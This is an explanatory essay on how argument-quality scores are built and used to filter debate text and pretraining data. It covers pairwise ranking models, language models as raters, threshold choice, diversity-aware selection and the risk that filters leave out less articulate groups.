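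Researchers then have to turn the comparisons into scores. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) describes an earlier dataset whose makers did this with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A common alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = a ÷ (a + b)

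Suppose raters prefer A to B in 8 of 12 comparisons, and B to C in 9 of 12. A is then twice as strong as B (8 to 4), and B is three times as strong as C (9 to 3), so strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit the results exactly. The model predicts that raters would prefer A to C 6/7 of the time, or 86%, although nobody has compared them. With more arguments, an exact fit is rare, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

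The model can fill in missing comparisons, so researchers don't have to pay raters to compare every pair. A topic with 64 arguments has 2,016 possible pairs, and doubling the number of arguments roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The strengths are only relative, which is a drawback for a filter. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would fit the example equally well. If raters compare arguments only within a topic, the best argument on a topic where most are weak can score as high as the best on a topic where most are good. A builder can use Bradley-Terry scores to keep the top fifth of the arguments on each topic, but needs other evidence to decide whether those arguments are any good.

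### Language models as raters

A language model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply. In early tests, a model's repeated scores agreed with each other much more closely than scores from different people did. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to score 304 forum arguments several times. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters and for scales with several steps. PaLM 2 reached 0.99 across its own runs when it gave scores without explanations, compared with 0.40 among three human experts. This shows that the model was consistent, but not that it judged quality well, since a model that always preferred longer arguments would be just as consistent.

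The comparison between models and people covered only arguments on which the human raters were unanimous. For overall quality, the experts were unanimous on 134 of the 304 arguments. On the unanimous arguments, the raters' agreement with PaLM 2 was moderate for most dimensions and reached 0.71 at best. A filter also has to score arguments that raters disagree on, such as the other 170.

The same study recommends adding a model to a team of human raters, because adding five PaLM 2 runs raised the experts' alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding one run lowered it to 0.37, and agreement rose above the experts' own level only after three runs. The increase presumably came from the runs agreeing with one another, so it is poor evidence that the scores became more accurate.

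*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026) describes a larger test of 12 language models with publicly downloadable weights. The models compared 13,952 pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already judged. The pairs came from 1,271 debate portal arguments on 20 topics. For each pair, the model chose the better argument or a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The researchers ran each model three times, took the majority answer, and fitted Bradley-Terry rankings to compare with the human rankings.

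The best model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, given three example judgements for each topic. Its reported kappa with the crowd workers was 0.493, which researchers usually call moderate. This is less impressive compared with the paper's baselines, since random answers scored 0.286 and always answering A scored between 0.41 and 0.44. Random answers normally have a kappa near 0, so the 0.493 can't be compared directly with IBM's figures.

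Llama gave the same answer as the crowd worker 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering A and 36% for answering at random. If Llama chose A, B and ties about as often as people did, the usual formula would give a kappa of around 0.2.

The rankings are better evidence that the model can recognise quality. Llama's Bradley-Terry scores had a correlation of 0.473 with the human scores, and the rank correlations were 0.477 (Spearman's) and 0.327 (Kendall's). The Kendall figure means that the model and the crowd put about two thirds of pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Always answering A gave correlations of about 0.1. Two other models chose B so often that their rankings had almost no relation to the human ones, yet their reported kappas were between 0.33 and 0.40.

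It is hard to say how much better a model could have done, because only one person judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The models were also more than a year old by then and well behind the best of 2026.

Tests of newer models on related tasks suggest that part of the problem will remain. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) covers legal arguments written by models that include OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two human experts compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Both experts and the language models used as judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges also consistently rated the older GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither expert put it last. Better models can't match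 human judgement more closely than people match each other, unless researchers first decide which people's judgement to use as the standard.

In a second test, reported in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), people and models scored 73 claims produced by AI research tools from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first human rater 56% of the time, about as often as a second person did (58%). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19% of the time. It ranked the three research tools in the same order as the human, but its scores were much higher. For the top tool, the human's average was 2.71 and Claude's was 4.42. A threshold of 4 chosen with one model may therefore let through far more text with another, even if both rank the text similarly. Builders who change the model behind a filter have to reset the threshold, and should separately check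 whether the new model favours one side.

### Do longer arguments get higher scores?

Length was one of the best predictors of the slider ratings, and it also helps predict expert scores. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, tried to predict three experts' scores for 304 debate portal posts. Always guessing the average score for overall quality was off by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 3. A model that used only measures of length was off by 0.36, slightly better than one that used length together with seven other kinds of information (0.37). They write that this result calls the validity of the scores into question.

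Some correlation between the scores and length can be defended, because a writer who gives two reasons and answers an objection will usually write more than one who only asserts a conclusion. Wachsmuth and Werner accept this up to a point. They also found that removing the length measures from the full model hardly changed its accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the scores don't depend on length, because other features, such as counts of spelling errors, also tend to rise with length.

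IBM addressed the length problem from the start by limiting arguments to between 35 and 210 characters. Within that range, length had a correlation of only 0.21 or 0.22 with the weighted average. A fine-tuned version of Google's language model BERT reached 0.52, and because of the noise in the scores, even a perfect predictor could reach only about 0.77. So BERT mostly learned something other than length. But as Wachsmuth and Werner point out, limits like these also exclude deeper reasoning. And results from such short arguments don't show how the same scorer would treat a forum, where replies can range from three words to three hundred.

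Gretz and colleagues tested the method on the Santa Cruz sentences, using those ratings instead of IBM's for training. They trained BERT on one topic and used it to predict the scores on another. The relative error fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on gay marriage and from 0.81 to 0.71 on gun control. It was 0.96 on the death penalty and 1.01 on evolution, no better than guessing the average. Even this stronger model predicted poorly on the two topics where an earlier filter had removed most of the easy cases.

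### When raters disagree, is somebody wrong?

A low kappa could mean that raters were careless, that the text was ambiguous, or that careful readers want different things from an argument. Averaging the votes treats the disagreement as noise in all three cases.

In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) had linguists and crowd workers score text from several kinds of website. The two groups' average scores agreed fairly well on answers from a question-and-answer site, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.53. On debate forum posts, alpha was only 0.11 to 0.21, although the researchers had tried to pick posts that need little context. Ambiguity is common in debates. In one post, somebody defends censorship on the grounds that their government doesn't allow free speech, "so I have to argue for this side". Three linguists scored its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2 out of 5.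 The post is feeble as a sincere defence of censorship but rather good as a joke attacking it, so the average of 2.7 describes neither reading.

Other disagreements depend on who the raters are, and most datasets give little information about them. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) surveys 103 datasets, 89 of which include English text. People rated the arguments in 85 of them. The researchers found no information about the raters' backgrounds for 45 of those datasets, and only three of the 85 recorded political views. Where the raters were colleagues or students of the dataset's makers and information about them was available, they were always highly educated, often in language technology.

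Romberg and colleagues also compared three groups who had rated the same 304 debate portal arguments. Agreement on overall quality (alpha) was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students and 0.14 among crowd workers. When they pooled the experts with the students, it fell to 0.13. They calculated that a model that predicted the experts' average scores perfectly would still miss the students' averages by 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 3. The students' averages had almost no relation to the experts', so the students weren't just more generous.

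Romberg and colleagues therefore object to removing raters for disagreeing with their peers, because this treats a different view as a mistake and leaves a more uniform group. The Santa Cruz researchers removed raters in this way. IBM's weighted average is milder and reduces the influence of raters who often disagree with the rest. If eight raters each have a reliability of 0.15 and two with a different outlook each have 0.05, the two cast 20% of the votes but have 8% of the weight. IBM had also recruited its 600 raters from people whose answers had agreed well with others' in earlier tasks.

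One objection to keeping all raters is that careless ones add noise. Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate errors from differences in judgement. But the experts whose agreement had an alpha of 0.44 had written the quality scheme themselves, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their disagreement.

IBM also used hidden test questions, which can catch careless raters without punishing unusual ones. Some of its stance questions had known answers, and IBM removed people who failed more than 20% of them, typically 5 to 10% of contributors. These tests are much easier to defend than a rule based on agreement about quality, because someone who can't tell whether an argument supports banning payday loans probably isn't reading it, while someone who reads it and wouldn't use it in a speech may simply have different standards.

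Dataset makers can also publish the individual ratings, as they did for 24 of the 103 datasets, so that others can see how different groups voted. Suppose a fifth of the raters belong to a religious minority, and 90% of them would recommend a certain argument, compared with 30% of the other raters. The overall score is 0.42, so a filter at 0.5 drops the argument even though most of the minority would recommend it. A model trained to predict each group's score separately could flag it. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could teach language models to judge an argument for a particular audience and purpose. Someone would still have to choose the audience, but the choice would be written down.

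## Where should the threshold be set?

Swanson and colleagues planned to summarise debates using only sentences with predicted scores above about 0.8 or 0.9. A year later, the Santa Cruz group settled on a threshold of 0.55. Misra, Ecker and Walker (2016) explain why in *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*.

### Faults that appeared in a larger sample

The researchers had expected to use the 2015 scorer unchanged. They ran it over all 159,169 sentences in their set of posts on gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Many of the top-scoring sentences were nearly the same, which was a problem because the researchers wanted as many facets as possible. Others weren't arguments at all. Many sentences with predicted scores above 0.91 had fewer than ten words, and a lot of these were a few stretched-out words like "HAHAHAHA". Many others had more than 70 words, mostly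 because the writer had typed several sentences without punctuation.

The 2015 model's features suggest how this happened. It relied heavily on sentence length, so it probably gave an unpunctuated paragraph a high score for being one long sentence. The length of the longest word was also among the best predictors for the gay marriage topic, so a long typed-out laugh may have raised the score too.

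Misra and colleagues attribute the sameness to the 2015 team's topic-word filter, but the filter covered only one of these three topics, the death penalty, so it can be only part of the explanation. The model itself probably contributed. Its four best predictors on the death penalty were "penalty", "death penalty", "death" and "the death", so it would tend to give higher scores to sentences that name the topic, whatever else they contain.

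The researchers kept the same model but removed duplicates and gave a score of 0 to sentences with no verb or fewer than four dictionary words. They also limited their sample to sentences of 10 to 40 tokens (words and punctuation marks). These rules exclude the laughter and the run-ons, but they also exclude some good arguments. "But guns were made specifically to kill people", which human raters had found very clear, has only nine tokens, including the full stop.

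### The evidence for 0.55

To choose a threshold, the researchers divided the sentences into bands by predicted score, starting at 0.55, and drew random samples from each band. New raters then judged 6,188 sentences. For gay marriage and the death penalty, three raters used a scale with three levels:

- 3: the sentence is clear, and somebody could use it in an argument about the topic
- 2: the sentence is clear but doesn't seem to be part of such an argument
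- 1: the rater can't interpret the sentence as an argument

Unlike the slider, this scale separates clarity from whether a sentence makes an argument. But the researchers counted only a 3 as good and treated 1 and 2 alike, so the results don't show this distinction. For gun control, five raters answered yes or no.

| Topic | Sentences at the start | After the repairs | Rated | Judged good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
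| Gun control | 89,722 | 63,025 | 2,140 | 1,887 (88%) |
| Gay marriage | 51,543 | 40,306 | 2,062 | 1,745 (85%) |
| Death penalty | 17,904 | 11,435 | 1,986 | 1,520 (77%) |

Misra and colleagues concluded that a threshold of 0.55 "maintained both diversity and quality". The ratings support the claim about quality, since about five in six of the sampled sentences were good. The paper doesn't measure diversity. The graph they present as evidence shows only the share of good arguments in each score band, and only for the death penalty. The claim about diversity is still plausible, because topic words raise a sentence's score, so lower-scoring sentences should repeat them less.

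The researchers could have tested the claim with a model they built for the same paper, which predicts how similar two sentences' arguments are on a scale from 0 to 5. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with human judgements, compared with 0.68 between pairs of human raters. The researchers could have used it to group the sentences with quality scores above 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9, and checked whether a lower threshold let in more facets.

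It is also hard to justify a threshold of 0.55 over 0.45, because no sentence in the sample scored below 0.55. Without ratings for lower-scoring sentences, nobody can tell how much of the quality comes from the scorer and how much from the repairs. This matters most for the death penalty, where the 2015 model had barely worked. If, say, 70% of all the repaired death penalty sentences are good, a filter that raises this to 77% achieves very little.

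The percentages may not equal the filter's precision either. Suppose 90% of the sentences in the top band and 60% of those in the bottom band are good, but the bottom band holds three times as many sentences. Equal samples from the two bands would give an estimated precision of 75%, while the true precision for the whole corpus would be 67.5%. Misra and colleagues don't report how many sentences each band holds.

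### Does repetition protect rare arguments?

A simple model can test the argument by Swanson and colleagues that repetition protects the important facets of a debate. Suppose each statement of a facet has the same probability p of passing the filter, independently of the others. The probability that the filter removes all n statements is then:

probability of losing the facet = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of statements that pass (p) | Stated 3 times | Stated 10 times | Stated 50 times |
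|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | almost 0% |

With an extremely strict filter, even 50 statements may not be enough. If 10% of statements pass, people have to state a facet 29 times before it has a 95% chance of surviving.

The filter is therefore more likely to lose a rare point when the corpus is small. A point that appears in one of every 5,000 sentences would come up about 18 times in the gun control posts and three or four times in the death penalty posts. With p at 10%, the filter would lose the point about 15% of the time on gun control and about 70% of the time on the death penalty.

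The model is also too optimistic, because statements of the same facet tend to pass or fail together. For example, suppose people state two facets 50 times each. A fifth of the statements of the first facet pass, but none of the second do, because people usually make that point in short replies that depend on the thread. The average pass rate is 10%, so the formula gives each facet a 0.5% chance of disappearing, but the filter always removes the second one. Similarly, if one user pastes the same sentence 50 times, the scorer gives every copy the same score, so the facet has one chance of passing instead of 50.

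A facet can also become much rarer without disappearing. If 500 sentences state a common facet and 50 state a rarer one, the ratio between them is 10 to 1. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second pass the threshold, 150 and 5 sentences remain, and the ratio becomes 30 to 1. A system that draws on the remaining sentences would seldom use the rarer facet.

There is some evidence that unusual arguments get lower scores. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) had a professional debater write up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, without seeing the arguments. A key point is a short statement of an argument that many people make, such as "Parents are not qualified as teachers" in a debate about banning homeschooling. Crowd workers then tried to match 6,568 arguments from IBM's larger dataset to the key points. They matched 72.5% to at least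 one key point, found no match for 4.7%, and were divided about the rest.

Arguments that matched no key point had an average IBM score of 0.75, which roughly means that 75% of raters would recommend them for a speech. The average was 0.84 for arguments that matched one key point and 0.91 for those that matched several. The unmatched arguments were also shorter, at about 16 tokens, compared with 19 and 24 for the other two groups. A high threshold would therefore remove a larger share of the arguments the debater had not expected. The researchers had already dropped arguments scoring below 0.5, which probably made the gap look smaller than it is.

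It is less clear why unmatched arguments score lower. Some are probably vague, and a filter should drop those. Raters may also have preferred the longer arguments because they give more detail. But at least one unmatched argument gives a clear reason, that human cloning would make overpopulation worse. The debater hadn't listed that point, so filtering it out would leave the system with one fewer reason to give.

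### A strict threshold for a few sentences

In a second paper, *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020) automated the debater's part of the work. Their method, key point analysis, takes a large collection of comments and produces a short list of points, with the share of comments that make each one. It has four main steps:

1. The program selects candidate key points from the comments. A candidate must be a single sentence of at most 12 tokens (10 in one dataset), must not start with a pronoun, and must have a predicted quality score above a threshold.
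2. A second model estimates how well each comment matches each candidate. The program assigns each comment to its best match, if that match is strong enough.
3. The program ranks the candidates by how many comments it has assigned to them.
4. It goes down the list, removes any candidate that is too similar to a higher one, and reassigns the comments.

The researchers scored three kinds of text with the same method but had to set very different thresholds. To keep about 20% of the comments as candidates in each case, they chose 0.7 for IBM's arguments, 0.4 for comments from a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, and 0.35 for reviews of hotels, cars and electronics. A threshold that works on one collection can be far too strict for another, so builders should check a published threshold against their own text before using it.

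The best feature of this method is that a comment can fail the strict threshold and still raise the ranking of the point it makes. The threshold only decides which sentences can become key points. For the argument data, the researchers removed just the lowest-scoring 10% of comments before matching. Builders of debating systems could do something similar, using nearly all of the forum text to find out which points people make and a strict filter only to choose the sentences that express them.

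The results were fairly good. When the program had to assign every argument to one of ten key points, it got about 79% right. It found nine points in favour of abolishing "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences for a third offence. The most common was that the laws unfairly punish people for three minor offences (30% of comments), and one of the least common was that they target men of colour (5%). The researchers also compared 70 automatic key points with a human expert's. Ten were essentially the same, 32 were closely related, 16 were only remotely related and 12 were unrelated.

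Key point analysis doesn't protect rare arguments, though. It ranks points by how many people make them, so a list of five or ten leaves out the least common ones. When the program must assign every comment to a key point, it also counts a rare argument under a point its writer didn't make. In the earlier dataset, Bar-Haim and colleagues discarded 135 of the debater's 378 key points because each had fewer than three matching arguments.

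The simple rules have drawbacks too. The pronoun rule is meant to exclude sentences like "They never work", but applied literally it would also exclude "We didn't evolve from apes", which the Santa Cruz raters found almost perfectly clear. The two projects' length rules overlap only for sentences of 10 to 12 tokens. Misra and colleagues required at least 10 because they wanted sentences with enough content, while key point analysis allows at most 12 because its sentences serve as headlines.

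### Choosing sentences that add something new

A threshold applies to each sentence separately. But if a response pool already holds a hundred sentences about criminals ignoring gun laws, another one adds almost nothing, even if it scores 0.95. A sentence about guns and suicide might add much more with a score of 0.7.

Maximal marginal relevance, a rule from research on document search, takes this into account. It selects items one at a time, and penalises each remaining item for its similarity to those it has already chosen. In its original form, the rule balances similarity against relevance to a search query. With a quality score in place of relevance, each step picks the sentence with the highest value of:

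value = λ × quality − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest sentence already chosen

The builder sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule simply takes the highest-scoring sentences, and lower values put more weight on variety. In this invented example, the rule has already chosen the first sentence because it has the highest quality:

| Sentence | Quality | Similarity to the first sentence | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 0.8 |
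|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminals ignore gun laws." | 0.95 | – | chosen first | chosen first |
| "Gun laws don't stop criminals." | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| "A gun in the home raises the risk of suicide." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The rule next picks the suicide argument if λ is 0.5, or the second sentence about criminals if λ is 0.8. A plain threshold of 0.8 would keep both sentences about criminals and drop the one about suicide.

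The rule can't replace a threshold altogether, because nonsense is also different from everything else. If "HAHAHA" has a quality of 0 and no similarity to any other sentence, its value is 0, almost the same as the 0.01 for the second sentence about criminals. Once the good, distinct sentences ran out, the rule would start to pick nonsense. It is safer to remove the worst text with a low threshold first and then apply the rule to the rest.

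Builders also have to be careful about how they measure similarity. On Misra and colleagues' scale, two sentences about the same facet can score 3 out of 5 even if they take opposite sides. If a system had already selected a sentence saying that the death penalty deters murder, the rule would penalise a sentence saying that it doesn't. The system could then end up with only one side's view on each facet. Applying the rule separately to each side avoids this.

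To choose the threshold, a builder could have people rate a few hundred sentences from the whole range of scores and label each one with its facet and side. For each possible threshold, the builder could then calculate the share of kept sentences that are good and count the facets that remain on each side. This would show how many facets are lost as precision rises, although a sample of that size could still miss very rare facets.

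The best threshold also depends on how much harm a bad sentence does. If a good sentence brings a benefit b and a bad one does harm c, a sentence is worth keeping when its probability of being good is above c ÷ (b + c). If c is three times b, that probability is 75%. A bad sentence can do a lot of harm in a chatbot that repeats stored sentences word for word, and Debbie's builders selected much more strictly than Misra and colleagues did. A model trained on the sentences never has to repeat any particular one, so a single bad sentence should do less harm and a looser filter may be better.

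### Strict and loose filters in pretraining

Developers of language models also have to choose a threshold when they filter web pages for pretraining. Their filters usually score whole documents, often on how educational they are or how much they resemble a trusted collection, rather than on argument quality. But researchers can train models on the text that different filters keep and compare the results, which nobody did with the Santa Cruz sentences.

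One finding is that the best filter becomes looser as developers use more computing power. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with a filter that favours documents resembling benchmark questions. On one pool of web text, the best choice went from keeping the top 3% of documents to keeping the top 10% as computing power increased. The researchers fitted this formula, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

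best percentage to keep = 0.006 × C^0.14

Ten times as much computation therefore raises the best percentage by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.4. On a second pool, the exponent was 0.25, which gives a factor of about 1.8. For a training run of 10²³ operations, the predicted best percentages were 10% for the first pool and 30% for the second. It makes sense that the best percentage rises with computation, because a strict filter leaves less text and a large model then has to read the same documents repeatedly.

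Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and argue that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then measured how well each model predicted the next word in three other collections of text. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample once they had trained on it for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

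*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers selected about 5% of the documents in a German web collection for being coherent, informative and educational. They trained one model on this core, repeating it 3.6 times, and another on a single pass through a random selection of the same total length. The model trained on the core averaged 39.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the other. The advantage was slightly larger for models with a billion parameters, and it remained when the researchers repeated the core seven times.

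The two results are probably compatible, because the German models had far less training relative to the amount of text available. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, a model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat a standard filter. It needed about three passes for a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten for a sample of 10 billion. The German collection holds roughly 390 billion tokens, judging by the number and average length of its documents, and the longest run on random text covered only about half of that. If the same pattern holds, a strict filter should still have given better results at that point. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to be better for English at present too. They estimate that unfiltered text would beat the standard filter on a full Common Crawl collection only at about 10³⁰ operations, some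 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs.

Strict filtering only helps if the filter also selects good text. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested another team's filter, which kept 14% of the documents in the same German collection. The model trained on those documents scored 33.1, slightly worse than the model trained on randomly selected text.

The studies also measured success differently. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on how well the models predicted text, while the German study used benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can improve one without improving the other. It studies a common kind of filter, a classifier that learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text and keeps the pages most like the trusted collection. As the filter became stricter, the models generally answered more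 school science questions correctly. But for most of the trusted collections tested, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the trusted text itself.

The explanation is in the score. For an ideal classifier, it is:

score = h ÷ (h + w)

Here h is how common a kind of document is in the trusted collection, and w is how common it is in the web pool. If h and w are both 2%, the score is 0.5. If h is 1% and w is 0.1%, the score is 0.91. The second kind scores higher, although the first is twice as common in the trusted collection, because the score depends on how rare a kind of text is on the web as well as how common it is in the trusted collection. Nait Saada and colleagues found that high-scoring text also tends to resemble the benchmarks, and they recommend using such filters to remove bad text rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" set.

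Other researchers have tried to select for quality and diversity together, much as maximal marginal relevance does. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave each possible selection of documents a combined score:

α × log(average quality) + (1 − α) × log(diversity)

The weight α (alpha) plays the same role as λ. Diversity here means how differently the documents would change a model's parameters during training. On one collection, models trained on the combined selection averaged 54.0 across ten benchmarks, compared with 53.0 when selecting for quality alone and 52.5 when selecting at random. The combined selection did better than quality alone even though its average quality score was lower (2.95 compared with 3.18). On a second collection, selecting for quality alone scored 44.6, slightly worse than the 45.1 from selecting at random, while the combined selection reached 46.5. Some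 of these differences are small enough that another training run might change them.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that whether it is better to select text by quality or by diversity depends on the subject. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, they kept 40% of a web collection using each method. The quality filter led to an average score of 50.2 on general benchmarks, compared with 48.9 for the diverse selection. The diverse selection gave better results at predicting computer code, and the researchers argue that the quality filter had removed too much text about code. The quality filter still gave better results on code than random selection without a filter.

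### Benchmarks don't measure diversity of opinion

These gains don't show that a filter preserves a range of opinions, because the benchmarks mostly consist of questions with one correct answer, many of them about science or everyday situations. A model could learn to answer a question about photosynthesis just as well from text that contained no arguments against the death penalty. A filter that removed those arguments and kept more textbooks would probably raise the benchmark score.

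The diversity measures in these studies have a similar limitation. Ma and colleagues represent each document as a list of numbers that reflects its content, and favour documents that differ from those already selected. By this measure, a page of code is very different from a post about the death penalty, but two posts that disagree about whether executions deter murder may look almost identical because they share most of their vocabulary. A selection that includes recipes, code and sports reports could therefore score very well on diversity while containing only one side of the deterrence debate.

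Aynetdinov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their models for bias, and that repeating a small set of educational text several times might amplify any bias it contains. To find out whether a filter narrows the range of opinion, researchers would have to label the positions and reasons in samples of both the text it keeps and the text it discards.

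## Whose arguments does a quality filter leave out?

Misra and colleagues worried at the end of their 2016 paper that their filter might "eliminate arguments made by less articulate citizens". The filter pooled all the posts on a topic and scored each sentence without regard to who had written it. To address this, they planned to try including at least one argument from every speaker in a debate, and sampling each side separately.

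Losing an unclear sentence matters little if other people make the same point more clearly. The filter does more damage if the people who write less clearly also have different reasons. Suppose former prisoners post about the death penalty mostly in short, angry replies, and nobody else mentions how an execution affects other inmates. A filter that removes their replies also removes that reason from the selected text.

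Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether argument quality scores differ between groups of speakers or between dialects. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth warn that a scoring model may learn to judge one group's arguments as better, but they studied debate text rather than scores. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of scores for arguments on the two sides of a debate either, although Gretz and colleagues had raters mark the side of every argument in IBM's larger dataset.

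Parts of the test would be easy to run. The Internet Argument Corpus doesn't record writers' backgrounds, but it distinguishes between authors, so anyone could count how many lose all their sentences at a threshold of 0.55. Debate.org's user profiles would allow a rough comparison by education, ethnicity or politics.

### How a threshold enlarges a small gap

A small difference between two groups' average scores can become a large difference in how much of their text passes a strict filter. For example, suppose that both groups' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with invented averages of 0.50 for group A and 0.45 for group B. Both have a standard deviation of 0.23, about the spread of the human ratings in the Santa Cruz data.

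The share of a group's sentences that passes depends on how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the group's average:

share that passes = 1 − Φ((threshold − average) ÷ 0.23)

Here Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given point.

| Threshold | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Group B's share of the kept text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 41% | 33% | 1.25 | 44% |
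| 0.75 | 14% | 9.6% | 1.4 | 41% |
| 0.90 | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 38% |

The last column assumes the groups wrote equal amounts. The ratio rises because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end, and any high threshold is closer to the end of group B's curve.

Real scores can't go below 0 or above 1, and many Santa Cruz sentences scored exactly 0, so the true figures would differ somewhat. The gap could also have a larger effect than the table shows, because a filter uses a model's predictions, which usually vary less than the human ratings. With a standard deviation of 0.16 and the same two averages, the ratio at 0.90 would be about 2.5.

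The cause of the gap doesn't change the arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to do about the gap. Group B may really write less clearly, the raters may be unfamiliar with its dialect, or the scoring model may give higher scores to long sentences when group B writes short ones.

### Separate thresholds and quotas

A builder who knows which group each sentence comes from can set a separate threshold for each group. If each group in the example wrote 1,000 sentences, a common threshold of 0.55 would keep 414 from group A and 332 from group B. Thresholds of about 0.575 for group A and 0.525 for group B would keep 373 from each. This replaces 41 of group A's sentences that scored just above 0.55 with 41 of group B's that scored just below it, and lowers the average score of the kept text from 0.710 to 0.708.

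That loss is very small, but it grows quickly with the gap. If group B averaged 0.30, equal pass rates would require thresholds of about 0.64 and 0.44, and the average would fall from 0.70 to 0.68. A gap four times as large lowers the average by nearly twenty times as much. These figures hold only if the scores are fair. If group B's sentences are scored too low, separate thresholds could improve the text.

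The main obstacle is finding out which group each writer belongs to. Forum posts rarely include that information, and guessing a writer's ethnicity or education from their prose is unreliable and intrusive. A writer's side in a debate is much easier to identify, because users of CreateDebate and ConvinceMe choose one when they post. Keeping the 500 highest-scoring sentences from each side gives a builder enough material for both, even if the scores favour one. But the selection no longer shows how many people hold each view. If a forum has 3,000 sentences against gun control and 1,000 for it, an equal sample makes opinion there look evenly divided.

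The builder needs only usernames to apply the rule that every speaker contributes at least one argument. The rule would help people who post little. Suppose somebody in group B wrote three sentences whose scores are independent. The chance that none passes is about 30% at a threshold of 0.55 and 93% at 0.90. Under the rule, the builder takes that person's best sentence, which would score 0.64 on average.

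The rule works worst for people who wrote a single sentence, because the builder has no others to choose from. Their sentences would average 0.45, and if all somebody wrote was "Sorry but you fail again", the builder has to keep it. This would happen often on a forum where most users comment only a few times. A sensible compromise is to keep each speaker's best sentence only if it scores above a low minimum, such as 0.3. Limiting how many sentences each person can supply would also stop a few heavy posters from filling the response pool.

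### Bias in the debates before filtering

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth looked for social bias in three unfiltered collections: Debate.org, the Internet Argument Corpus, and ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. For each collection, they trained a word embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers.

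They then applied the Word Embedding Association Test. One version checks whether typical European-American first names are closer to pleasant words, such as "freedom", than typical African-American names are. A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means the European-American names are closer. Three such tests gave 0.41, 0.57 and 0.58 for Debate.org, and 0.29, 0.36 and 0.13 for the Internet Argument Corpus. A widely used model trained on Common Crawl scored between 1.38 and 1.58, so by this measure the debate sites were less biased than the web in general.

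Some of the results rest on very little text. In one test, the European-American names appeared about 55 times as often as the African-American ones. On Debate.org, "Sarah" also often meant the politician Sarah Palin. The method measures what people write about a group, not how well the group's own arguments score. Still, running the same tests before and after filtering would show whether a filter makes the bias worse.

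### What audits of web filters found

There is more evidence about the filters developers use to choose web pages for pretraining. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3. This classifier estimates the probability that a document is "high quality", with Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as its trusted collection. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and compared the average scores of 968 schools with local statistics.

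Articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the researchers held the others constant. A doubling of local house prices, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, raised a school's average by one point. But the effects add up. One school might be in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and another in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. By the researchers' estimates, the first school's articles would score about 12 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

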